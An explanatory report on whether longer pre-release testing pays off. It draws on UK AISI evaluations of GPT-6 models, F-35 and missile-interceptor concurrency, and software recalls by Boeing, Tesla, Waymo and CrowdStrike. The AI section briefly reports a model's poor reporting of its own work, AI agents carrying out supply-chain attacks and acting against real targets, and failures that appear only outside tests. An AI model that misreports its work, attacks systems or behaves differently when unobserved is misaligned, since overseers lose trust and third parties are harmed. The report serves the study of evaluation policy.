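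AISI announced the findings on December 1, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and almost three months after it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 and that the public version had stricter protections, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Waiting for the result might not have changed OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra, because the company had already put the model at the top level of its cyber scale and a better score could not have raised it further. The result might still have led OpenAI to strengthen particular safeguards.

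### Longer runs and better tools

Some abilities appear only when a model has enough time to work. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, at a cost of $429. A tester who stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded at least half of the model's successes as failures. AISI found that raising the compute limit changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how quickly the most capable models seem to be improving.

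Long test runs are a strong argument against testing periods of a few days. Testers can start many runs at once, but if each takes nearly two days, they have little time to read the results, correct a mistake and try again. Extra weeks therefore help more with long runs than with short automated tests.

A longer test before release can cover some of the tools and products a model will be used with, but not those that nobody has invented yet. Help Net Security reported AISI's view that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could all improve on its test results. Testers can try the best tools they have by release day, but customers will later build others, and the developer may put the model into new products, as OpenAI did with its always-on agents.

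### Which flaws another few weeks would catch

Extra weeks of testing are most likely to catch flaws that occur at least once in a few thousand runs, in situations that testers have already thought of. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor reporting of its own work was a flaw of this kind, and so was the supply-chain behaviour once AISI knew to look for it. Extra weeks also help when a single task takes days, when a test needs repair, or when testers have not yet seen the final version.

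AISI knew to look for this failure because AI agents had already acted against real targets. Its method might be expanded to find related failures, but according to Help Net Security, the institute calls detecting entirely new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question". More testing time is also unlikely to reveal a very rare failure, behaviour that a model shows only outside tests, or an ability that depends on something other people invent later.

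The value of a delay depends on what testers would do with it. Running the same automated questions for three more weeks may add almost nothing, but using that time to finish a test for a failure that has already occurred in another model could change the decision to release.

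## What happened when weapons were produced before their testing ended?

Weapons programmes have a much longer record of early release than AI does, and government auditors have published a good deal of it. They can count the units the military bought before testing ended and estimate the cost of fixing them. Their best-documented case is the F-35 fighter, which American factories were building at close to full speed years before the Pentagon finished the tests required to approve full-rate production.

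### How the Pentagon buys a weapon

Glass (1988), in the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, described the usual sequence for developing and testing a weapon. Engineers explore several designs and build prototypes, then develop one design in full. During development, they run developmental tests to check under controlled conditions whether the weapon meets its technical specifications. Later, in operational tests, testers try production-standard units in realistic field conditions to find out whether the weapon would work in combat.

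Production also starts in steps. The factory first builds small numbers, known as low-rate production, to show that it can make the weapon and to supply units for the operational tests. If those tests go well, the Pentagon approves full-rate production. Congress made this sequence law in the 1987 defence authorisation act, which barred major programmes from going beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing was complete.

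Nearly every programme has some overlap between testing and production, because operational tests need units from the production line. People disagree about how many more units the military should buy while the tests continue. Of the 31 major programmes that Glass surveyed, 13 had a high degree of overlap.

### Why buyers don't wait

The main reason to start producing a weapon before its testing ends is urgency. The United States did this in both world wars, for depth charges against German submarines and for the atomic bomb, when a late weapon could be worse than a faulty one.

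Waiting also costs money. Navy and Pentagon officials interviewed for *Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009) said that idle design and production teams lose skilled people, and sometimes special tools, that a programme may never recover. One aircraft executive added that some parts go out of production during a long delay, so engineers have to replace them with newer, less proven ones. Waiting for tests to finish can therefore introduce new parts that need testing.

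Some motives for starting production early have little to do with defence. Glass noted that contractors may favour an early start because the government then commits production money sooner, and that managers may want to see a weapon delivered before they move to another job. A compressed schedule also gives fewer chances for budget cuts. Glass observed that the Pentagon cancels few programmes once low-rate production has begun. An early start therefore gives a programme some protection from cancellation if it later tests poorly.

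Others underestimate the risk. Birchler and colleagues cite a 1998 survey of 300 defence and industry risk analysts, which indicated that 26% of programme managers did not accept risk assessment at all.

Official policy has gone back and forth. In the 1960s the Pentagon encouraged overlap between testing and production. After trouble with the C-5 transport aircraft and other programmes, it adopted a policy of "fly before buy" in 1969. By 1977 its advisers were worried about how long weapons took and recommended overlap again. Ten years later a presidential commission wanted developers to finish testing prototypes before production began.

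### The F-35

The Pentagon started the F-35 programme in October 2001, with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. It expected to pay $233 billion for 2,866 aircraft in three versions, for the Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy, and to reach full-rate production in 2012. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has reviewed the programme every year since. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (April 2017), the Pentagon began without knowing enough about the aircraft's critical technologies or design, and planned for development, testing and production to overlap heavily.

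By 2010 the cost of each aircraft had risen past a limit in federal law, so the Pentagon had to certify to Congress that the programme was essential to national security. In March 2012 it set a new plan for 2,457 aircraft at a total cost of $395.7 billion, with full-rate production in 2019. GAO named the lack of knowledge and the overlap as major causes of the cost growth, but did not say how much each had contributed.

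The Pentagon also slowed its purchases, postponing 931 aircraft between 2001 and 2007 and another 450 by 2012. It therefore had far fewer early aircraft to correct than under the original plan. Even so, the programme had ordered 285 by the end of 2016, including 68 for other countries. In April of that year, about 20% of developmental testing remained, including difficult tests of the combat software, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2016).

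The Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for operations in July 2015, and the Air Force did the same in August 2016, though both services' aircraft had limited fighting ability. The Navy planned to wait for aircraft that were fully developed and tested.

Officials were too optimistic about the remaining work. In early 2017 the programme office assumed it could complete 384 test points (the individual checks in a flight-test plan) a month, although it had been averaging 220. It forecast a delay of five months, while GAO used the actual rate and forecast twelve. Baseline development ended in 2018, which fits GAO's forecast better.

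In April 2016 the Pentagon estimated the F-35 programme's concurrency costs at nearly $2 billion. These are the costs of retrofitting delivered aircraft to match later design corrections. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (August 2017) repeated the estimate. By June 2018 it had fallen to $1.4 billion, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018). All 213 aircraft already delivered needed retrofits, and the programme office expected to have bought more than 501 by the end of operational testing. Spread over 501 aircraft, the $1.4 billion comes to about $2.8 million each.

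That is about 0.3% of the $406 billion the Pentagon then expected to spend on developing and buying the F-35, but the estimate covers only changes to delivered aircraft. It leaves out the cost of redesign and delay, and the years in which squadrons had jets that couldn't do everything the military had ordered. A supporter of overlap could argue that getting hundreds of aircraft sooner was worth it, but would have to count these losses too.

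The estimate also leaves out flaws that the Pentagon chose not to fix. In 2008 Lockheed Martin found that the aircraft's cooling system needed more air pressure from the engine than planned. It asked for a change to the engine in 2013, but officials decided it was too late and accepted extra wear and maintenance instead. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) put the added cost over the life of the fleet at $38 billion, roughly 20 times the Pentagon's 2016 estimate for retrofits. Overlap doesn't fully explain this decision, because officials objected to reopening a finished engine design rather than to refitting engines already built.

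### The 108 early jets

In October 2017 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported that the head of the F-35 programme, Vice Admiral Mat Winter, had suggested leaving 108 early Air Force jets unmodified, which would have kept them short of full combat standard. Updating aircraft bought before testing ended involved more than 200 documented modifications, and the Air Force would have had to pay for these while also asking Congress for more new jets.

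The programme office replied that it knew of no current plan to leave the jets unmodified. It said it had given the military services data on that option but considered modification the best path. Grazier published the reply in *F-35 Program Office Finally Responds to Concurrency Orphan Report*. POGO, which campaigns for the military to finish combat testing before it buys in quantity, treated the episode as evidence for that policy. The reply confirms only that officials had studied leaving the jets unmodified, but they would have had no reason to study it if retrofits had been trivial.

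### Twelve years late to full-rate production

The Pentagon kept postponing its decision on full-rate production of the F-35 while deliveries continued. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) recorded that the Pentagon extended operational testing by nine months in 2019. The Pentagon then had to wait for a simulator.

| Date of plan or report | Full-rate production | Aircraft so far |
|---|---|---|
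| October 2001 | expected in 2012 | none |
| April 2017 | expected in April 2019 | 285 ordered |
| June 2018 | expected in October 2019 | 213 delivered |
| May 2020 | expected between September 2020 and March 2021 | almost 500 delivered |
| May 2024 | reached in March 2024 | more than 990 delivered |

Testers needed the simulator because real flights could not reproduce complex battles against modern defences. After years of delay, the programme certified it in September 2023 and ran the last 64 test scenarios the same month. The Pentagon's testing office delivered a classified report in February 2024, and the programme reached full-rate production in March.

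GAO noted that the factories had been working at or near full rate for several years. By May 2023 they had delivered more than 900 aircraft, over a third of the planned total. If the last tests had gone badly, the Pentagon could have slowed production and ordered more retrofits, but it had already bought a large fleet before testing was finished.

In 2018 the Pentagon also planned to leave some critical deficiencies unresolved until after the full-rate production decision, although its own policy was generally to fix them first. Programme officials thought it reasonable to resolve some deficiencies during production. After GAO objected, the Pentagon agreed to deal with all the critical deficiencies before the decision.

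Flaws also came to light outside testing. An F-35B crashed in December 2022, and the programme found that vibration in an engine fuel tube had contributed. It paused deliveries and approved a redesigned tube. In 2023 it also identified overloading of the Navy version's landing gear.

### Calculating the retrofit bill

Defense One's *Lockheed Is Delivering F-35s Late* quotes a GAO warning from 2022 that each additional aircraft built before the end of operational testing raises the risk of higher retrofit costs. For a single flaw, the bill is the number of units in the field when someone finds it, multiplied by the cost of fixing each one. For a whole programme, the bill is the sum over all the flaws:

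*R* = *N*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *N*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *N*<sub>k</sub>*c*<sub>k</sub>

Here *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of units in the field when testers find the first flaw, *c*<sub>1</sub> is the cost of fixing that flaw in one unit, and *k* is the number of flaws.

Suppose a factory delivers 10 aircraft a month and a flaw costs $2 million per aircraft to fix. If testers find the flaw in month 6, the military has 60 aircraft to fix and pays $120 million. If they find it in month 24, the military has 240 aircraft to fix and pays $480 million.

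The actual cost would probably be higher, because engineers need time to design a correction and the factory keeps building flawed aircraft until they finish. If the correction took six months to design, the flaw found in month 24 would affect 300 aircraft and cost $600 million. A second flaw, found in month 12 and costing $500,000 per aircraft, would add another $60 million even if it were corrected immediately.

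The military could avoid this $480 million retrofit bill by keeping the production line idle until testing ended, but it would then pay for the idle plant, and for rehiring and retraining if the workers left. If testing took 24 months and an idle line cost $25 million a month, waiting would cost $600 million, so building during the tests would be cheaper even if the retrofit were certain. At $10 million a month, waiting would cost $240 million, and building during the tests would be cheaper on average only if the chance of the flaw were below 50%.

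Low-rate production is a compromise between these two choices. At two aircraft a month, the factory keeps some of its workforce, and the flaw found in month 24 affects 48 aircraft at a cost of $96 million. The F-35 programme got little of this protection because its "low-rate" production was fast. In 2022, before operational testing was finished, it was acquiring up to 152 aircraft a year, almost 13 a month.

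The calculation leaves out the military value of having the aircraft early and the harm a flaw does before anyone finds it, such as a crash, which a retrofit can't undo. The calculation also assumes that someone will find the flaw. Pilots fly fighters regularly and notice many faults in ordinary use, but a missile interceptor sits in a silo until somebody fires it, so its faults can go unnoticed until then.

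### Missile interceptors

The American Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is designed to stop long-range missiles from North Korea and the Middle East. A rocket carries a device called a kill vehicle into space, where the device must steer itself into an incoming warhead. The two can approach each other at up to 10 kilometres per second, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (April 2012).

In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the military to deploy a first set of missile defences by 2004. To try to meet the deadline, the Missile Defense Agency developed the technology and designed, tested and built the system all at once. The Government Accountability Office acknowledged that this quickly produced a limited defence of five interceptors, but blamed the overlap for unexpected costs, delays, test problems and poor performance, in a report passage reprinted by the Center for Arms Control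 and Non-Proliferation.

By 2012 the agency had installed all 30 planned interceptors, some of an older version and some of a newer one, in Alaska and California. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a blog post about the newer version, noted that the agency had deployed interceptors before completing a successful intercept test. Two failures then forced the agency to stop both flight testing and production.

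Engineers found a design problem in the newer interceptor while it was still in production. The cost of the flight tests to confirm that the interceptor worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, according to GAO's summary in DefenceTalk's *Missile Defense Opportunity Exists to Strengthen Acquisitions by Reducing Concurrency*. The retrofit formula does not include this increase of roughly $760 million. GAO also warned that interceptors already in the field might need retrofits.

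Other missile defence programmes had similar trouble. In the 2011 fiscal year, test failures and an anomaly led the agency to suspend or slow production of three of the four types of interceptor it was making. One was the SM-3 Block IA, a ship-based missile that had hit its target even though a critical component behaved abnormally. The agency had planned to deliver 19 that year but delivered 6, and held back 12 while it investigated.

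Supporters of deploying the first interceptors argued that a doubtful defence was better than none. No enemy has fired a long-range missile at the United States, so nobody knows whether the interceptors would have worked. A partial defence is useful to leaders who know how unreliable it is, but it could be harmful if they trusted it and took greater risks in a crisis. Leaders could have learned only from tests whether that trust was justified.

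### Programmes where overlap worked

Some highly concurrent programmes went well. The Pentagon approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and Glass reports that the programme met its most important goals without significant cost increases or delays. Supporters of overlap also cite the Polaris submarine programme, the Minuteman missile and the F-5E fighter. But the first version of Minuteman had reduced range, which a 1983 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine mentioned while discussing the glitches that overlap makes more likely.

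Critics cite the B-1B bomber and the DIVAD anti-aircraft gun. The Pentagon authorised production of the B-1B about three years before developmental testing was due to end. Several years later, serious faults appeared in its equipment for jamming Soviet radar. The Army bought 146 DIVADs, but tests raised doubts about how well the gun worked at long range, and the programme ended in 1985.

To get beyond hand-picked cases, Glass compared 14 major weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s. The study measured concurrency as the share of initial operational testing time still to come when the Pentagon approved low-rate production:

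*C* = 100 × (*t*<sub>2</sub> − *p*) / (*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>)

In this formula, testing runs from *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>2</sub>, and *p* is the date production is approved. If testing lasts 12 months and production is approved after three, concurrency is 75%. Glass adjusted cost growth for inflation and changes in the number of units, and measured each delay relative to the programme's planned length.

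| Concurrency | Weapons | Average unit cost, as % of original estimate | Average delay, as % of planned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (66% or more) | 4 | 288 | 49 |
| Medium (33% to 66%) | 5 | 233 | 71 |
| Low (below 33%) | 5 | 193 | 59 |

One weapon, the Copperhead artillery shell, has a large effect on the averages, which seem to show that costs rise with concurrency. It cost 527% of its original estimate. Without it, the average for the high-concurrency group falls to 208%, below the medium group's.

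The correlation between concurrency and cost growth was 0.38, so concurrency accounted for about 14% of the variation in cost growth (0.38<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.14). In a sample of 14, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, nearly one time in five. Concurrency accounted for almost none of the variation in delay.

The study also included only weapons that the military eventually deployed. This excluded programmes that ended like DIVAD, so the study could have missed some of the worst results of overlap. If buyers tend to choose overlap when they trust a design, highly concurrent programmes would also start with fewer flaws, and the comparison would understate the danger of overlap.

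Other studies have not found a clear relationship either. A Pentagon advisory board looked at 62 programmes from 1940 to 1977 and found no correlation between concurrency and whether programmes met their goals for cost, schedule or performance. Birchler and colleagues measured concurrency as the share of development money authorised in the same years as production money, and found that it did not predict cost growth. In one comparison, programmes that planned little overlap did worse than those that planned a lot.

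These measures treat all overlap alike, although some kinds are much riskier than others. Birchler and colleagues give the example of a ship's mast, which a yard shouldn't build before engineers have settled the design of its antennas. The yard could reasonably build it if the only unfinished work was on a few components in the engine room. A study that records only dates or budgets can't distinguish these cases.

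The evidence that overlapping testing and production generally raises costs is therefore weak. The case against building in quantity while engineers are still uncertain about the main technologies is stronger. GAO criticised both the F-35 and the first missile interceptors for this.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target for AI models

The Pentagon has set a much faster schedule for AI. In a memo of January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to give its forces the latest frontier models within 30 days of public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department will also judge suppliers by this target, which the memo calls "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition", as quoted in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

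*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists test and evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that the Department of War intends to remove. It adds that the department's digital and AI office must set measures of deployment speed for priority projects, with monthly reports to a senior official. Monthly reports on speed give managers a strong reason to shorten tests unless somebody also measures what the tests find.

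Hegseth has kept some standards. He defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also ruled out models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Someone still has to test whether a model is truthful and secure enough for a particular military job, and whether it stays that way if the developer relaxes its refusals for military customers.

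Because the 30 days start at public release, the department will at first have to rely largely on the developer's own safety tests, along with whatever outside testers have finished by then. Tests of a product for civilian customers poorly predict its behaviour with military data and tools. The department has planned to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The institute also notes that the House and Senate committee versions of the 2026 defence act both called for teams from across the department to manage, oversee and assess AI models.

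Under a thirty-day limit, the department would have received the UK AI Security Institute's full study of GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks five days before the deadline, and the institute's Zero Energy result almost two months after it.

The department could keep testing a model after fielding it, as it did with the F-35. But a new model can reach every user on a network at once, while aircraft leave the factory a few at a time. Under Secretary Emil Michael told GovCIO Media that he wanted to get AI to the department's two million employees. Unless the department starts with a small group, a flawed model could go from no users to two million in a day, and the damage would depend on how quickly and cheaply the department could correct every copy.

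## How do software updates differ from hardware changes?

Software updates are much cheaper to copy and deliver than hardware changes. A company can write a correction once and send it to a million customers over the internet, while a manufacturer that finds a weak bracket has to make a new one and fit it to every machine. But engineers still have to find the fault, design a correction and check that it works, which can take as long for software as for hardware. A bad correction can also cause new damage.

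### Six points of comparison

| | Typical hardware change | Typical software update |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | Parts and labour for every unit | Almost nothing once the update exists |
| Time to reach every unit | Months or years, as units come in for work | Hours to months, if units are connected |
| Ability to undo | Mechanics must refit the old part | Often quick, if the unit still starts |
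| Spread of one error | Limited by the pace of installation | Can reach every unit at once |
| Need for retesting | Depends on what the part affects | Depends on what the code affects, which may be harder to trace |
| Dependence on other parts | Must fit the machine around it | Needs suitable computers and sensors, and users who understand the change |

A simple formula separates the costs of correcting a fault:

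*K* = *D* + *Nc* + *L*

*N* is the number of units and *c* is the cost of changing each one, as in the retrofit bill for weapons. *D* is the cost of designing and testing the correction, and *L* is what users lose while they wait for the correction or recover from it.

A software update mainly reduces *c*, the cost of applying a correction to each machine. Suppose design and testing cost $10 million and there are 1,000 machines. A hardware change at $50,000 per machine costs $60 million in total, while a software update at $10 per machine costs just over $10 million. Now suppose the machines are too dangerous to use until they are corrected, testing takes 60 days, and each idle machine loses its owner $5,000 a day. Both totals rise by $300 million, and the software update now costs 86% as much as the hardware change.

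Physical corrections can take many years to reach a fleet. Lockheed Martin needs permission to deliver an F-35 that doesn't fully meet its contract, and by March 2025 the programme had recorded 830 different such deviations. GAO found that 475 were still open and some had been open for 15 years. They included parts that cracked, corroded or came loose too early. The programme office could not give auditors a total cost or schedule for the corrections. In February 2026 the Pentagon said it would not set up a full tracking system until it better understood the benefits, according to GAO.

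Slow installation does have one advantage, because somebody may notice a faulty part before mechanics have fitted it to the whole fleet.

### New computers for the F-35

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a $1.9 billion package of new computers and software for the F-35. The aircraft needs it for many of the weapons, sensors and other improvements in Block 4, a larger modernisation programme. The Pentagon expected the first jets with TR-3 in July 2023. The software wasn't ready, so the military stopped accepting new jets that month, but Lockheed Martin kept building them. The company had to put 72 finished aircraft into long-term parking, according to Defense One's *Lockheed has cleared backlog of stored F-35s* (2025).

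The new computers were also late. GAO reported in May 2024 that the supplier had delivered only about 61% of the core processor sets by that February. The core processor is the jet's main computer, and an F-35 can't fly without it. In early tests, it failed to start under some conditions. To keep the assembly line moving, Lockheed Martin installed one of eight shared hardware kits in each jet during production, then removed it before finishing the aircraft.

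Hardware faults also slowed the work on the software. Some test pilots had to restart their entire radar and electronic warfare systems mid-flight. Engineers would normally look for the cause in recorded flight data, but the recording equipment was also faulty.

Although the software cost almost nothing to copy, finishing it would not have released the parked jets all at once, because officials had to inspect and certify each one. They usually certified 13 a month and planned to reach 20, but even at the higher rate, GAO expected the backlog to take about a year to clear.

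In July 2024 the Pentagon agreed to accept jets with interim software instead of continuing to wait for the full version, a decision that Breaking Defense (2024) described as a capitulation to persistent problems. Pilots could train in these jets but could not fly them in combat. The Pentagon withheld about $5 million for each jet. By May 2025 it had accepted 174, including all those that had been in long-term parking.

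Officials accepted unfinished jets because more than 100 might otherwise have been parked together at the contractor's sites, where a single storm or fire could have damaged many of them, and the government would have been liable for much of the loss. But the decision left the military with 174 new fighters that it couldn't use in combat. GAO partly blamed the programme for continuing to plan high production rates when TR-3 wasn't ready.

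Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. Parts shortages contributed, but programme officials named TR-3 as the main cause. In September 2025 they expected the first combat-capable TR-3 jets in 2026, three years behind schedule.

Older F-35s have the previous generation of computers, and officials told GAO they had no plan to give those aircraft the future Block 4 capabilities. A software update alone can't add these capabilities to the older aircraft.

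### The Boeing 737 MAX

The fix for the Boeing 737 MAX started as a change to one piece of software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. False readings made it push the nose down repeatedly before the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

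Boeing was already working on a correction when the second aircraft crashed. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration told other countries' authorities that it expected to mandate the design changes by April 2019. It grounded the model on March 13, 2019, and kept it grounded for about 20 months, until November 18, 2020.

Boeing's new MCAS software compares two sensors and switches the system off if they disagree. MCAS now normally pushes the nose down only once for each event, and never so hard that pilots can't overcome it by pulling back on the controls.

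During retesting in June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found another problem. A fault in a flight control computer could push the nose down, and the pilots took too long to correct it. Boeing redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers check each other. A wider review found bundles of wires too close together near the tail, where a short circuit could have had a similar effect. Airlines had to move the wires, so the fix required a hardware change as well as new software.

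The FAA also required new pilot training, including simulator time. Before an airline could carry passengers in a grounded MAX again, it had to test the aircraft's sensors and make a flight without passengers. In its *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published in August 2020, the agency reported more than 60,000 hours of work by its staff.

Airlines had 387 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft when the grounding began. Boeing kept building more and said in December 2019 that it had about 400 in storage. Loading the new software onto each aircraft cost little compared with keeping hundreds of airliners on the ground.

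The 20 months are not a fair measure of how long a software correction takes, because the FAA was re-examining a design it had already approved, after intense criticism of that approval, and the pandemic disrupted some of the work. But if the agency had kept to its April 2019 forecast, the aircraft would probably have returned to service with the computer and wiring faults still in place.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

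Tesla's recall of December 2023 came much closer to being a quick and cheap correction. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was concerned that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

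Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes a recall of 2,031,220 cars, some built as early as 2012. Tesla filed the report on December 12 and planned to start sending the software fix over the air that day or shortly afterwards. Owners did not have to visit a garage or pay anything.

| End of quarter | Cars with the remedy | Share of recalled cars |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
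| Third quarter of 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla's software remedy reached nine in ten recalled cars within about three and a half months, which would be extraordinarily fast for a mechanical repair. The remaining cars took much longer, and 23,728 still lacked the remedy two years after the recall.

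Deciding what to correct in Tesla's Autopilot took longer than sending the correction. NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot encountered stationary emergency vehicles. The recall came 28 months later. Even then, Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's analysis and was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation.

The remedy included larger warnings on some models, stricter checks on the driver's attention and a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. NHTSA closed its original investigation because of the recall. At the same time, on April 25, 2024, it opened another into whether the remedy worked (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

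The regulator had found 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) also reports that the agency's testers covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. One part of the remedy, a simpler way of switching Autopilot on and off, was optional for existing cars, and drivers could turn this option off again, even while driving.

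Twenty crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, because two million cars cover a great distance and there might have been 40 crashes with the old software. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would let it compare crash rates. The test with the covered camera is more direct evidence of a weakness, though it concerns only one situation.

The robotaxi company Waymo had a similar problem with a much smaller fleet. Its driverless cars had been passing school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo updated all 2,895 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported another violation within weeks, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

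A year later NHTSA opened an investigation into the update because most of the known incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If so, the first correction was probably inadequate and later ones worked. Software has the advantage that a company can send another update, but children were still at risk while Waymo fixed the problem.

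Other updates to cars seem to have worked the first time. NHTSA investigated 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking, and Tesla released an update in early 2022. Reports of the problem fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). Drivers may also have become less likely to complain, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. NHTSA closed the case in July 2026, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

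Software can sometimes make up for a weakness in hardware. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 because their power steering could fail. Quartz (2026) reported that the company used a remote update to deal with voltage irregularities and mechanical stress on parts of a circuit board. Without the update, a garage would have had to replace a component in each car. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026.

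### CrowdStrike's faulty file

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a small file, Channel File 291, that updated what Falcon looked for. Computers that loaded the file crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file and kept working.

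The computers crashed because Falcon's new method for detecting certain attacks was designed to use 21 pieces of information, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) identified this mismatch as the most important of several failings. It caused no problems with earlier files, which never needed the 21st item. The July file did need it, so Falcon tried to read past the end of the list. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

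CrowdStrike stress-tested the new method before first using it on March 5. Four files that used it, one in March and three in April, worked normally. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) explained that it had trusted those results and an automatic checker when it released the July file. The checker had a bug and let the file through. The earlier successes were weak evidence because none of those files used the part of the program that failed.

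The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Somebody had to start each of these in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If all 8.5 million computers had needed 15 minutes each, the total would have been about 2.1 million hours. Some recovered after several restarts, so the real total was probably lower. By July 29, ten days later, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

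CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But customers received files like Channel File 291 automatically and at about the same time. If the company had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Speed matters for security updates because attackers may already be using the method an update is meant to detect. But in CrowdStrike's case, an hour's delay would have reduced protection only slightly, and the fault was obvious within minutes. The company later added more deployment stages and acceptance checks for these files (*Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291*, 2024).

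### Do software faults cost more to fix late?

An old rule of software engineering says that a fault costs up to 100 times more to fix after delivery than at the start of a project. It comes largely from Barry Boehm, an American engineer who collected figures from companies such as IBM and TRW in the 1970s. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), Boehm reported that in large projects, correcting a mistake in the requirements once the software was in use cost about 100 times as much as correcting it immediately. In small projects, it cost only about four to six times as much.

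Boehm's explanation was that a late correction affects more finished work. If engineers misunderstand a requirement and notice the same week, they can rewrite a paragraph. If they notice after delivery, they may have to change the design, code, manuals and training material, then retest everything and get formal approval.

Later evidence doesn't support a fixed multiple. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Tim Menzies, William Nichols and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They found that engineers did not take consistently or substantially longer to resolve problems found in later phases than problems found soon after they were introduced.

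All the projects in the study used the Team Software Process, a method in which engineers plan carefully, record their time and review their work early. These teams may leave fewer deep mistakes that are expensive to correct later. Modern tools may also have reduced the cost of late changes since the 1970s. The study therefore shows that a steep increase is avoidable, at least for well-run teams, but it doesn't show that Boehm's figures were wrong for the projects they came from.

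Boehm had also moved away from a universal 100-fold rule. In a 2001 article with software researcher Victor Basili, he put the ratio at about five to one for small, non-critical systems. They added that good design could reduce the ratio even for large, critical systems by confining most corrections to small, separate parts of the program.

The study by Menzies and colleagues measured engineers' time, which belongs to *D* in the formula above, but not users' losses. An engineer could probably have corrected Channel File 291 as quickly in July as in March, but a correction in March would have meant much smaller losses for customers, such as airlines with grounded fleets.

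### When an update is cheap and safe

An update is most likely to be cheap and safe when the developer can try it on a few units first and any serious fault would show up there quickly. The units must also be able to return to the old version without a visit from a technician, even after a crash. A company that runs its program on its own servers, as many AI developers do, can restore the old version more easily than one whose program is installed on millions of customers' machines.

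The change should also have a limited effect on the rest of the system, so that engineers know what to retest. It should run on the computers people already have and not require them to learn new habits. Tesla's braking update seems to have met these conditions, and the regulator could use complaints to see whether the problem was going away.

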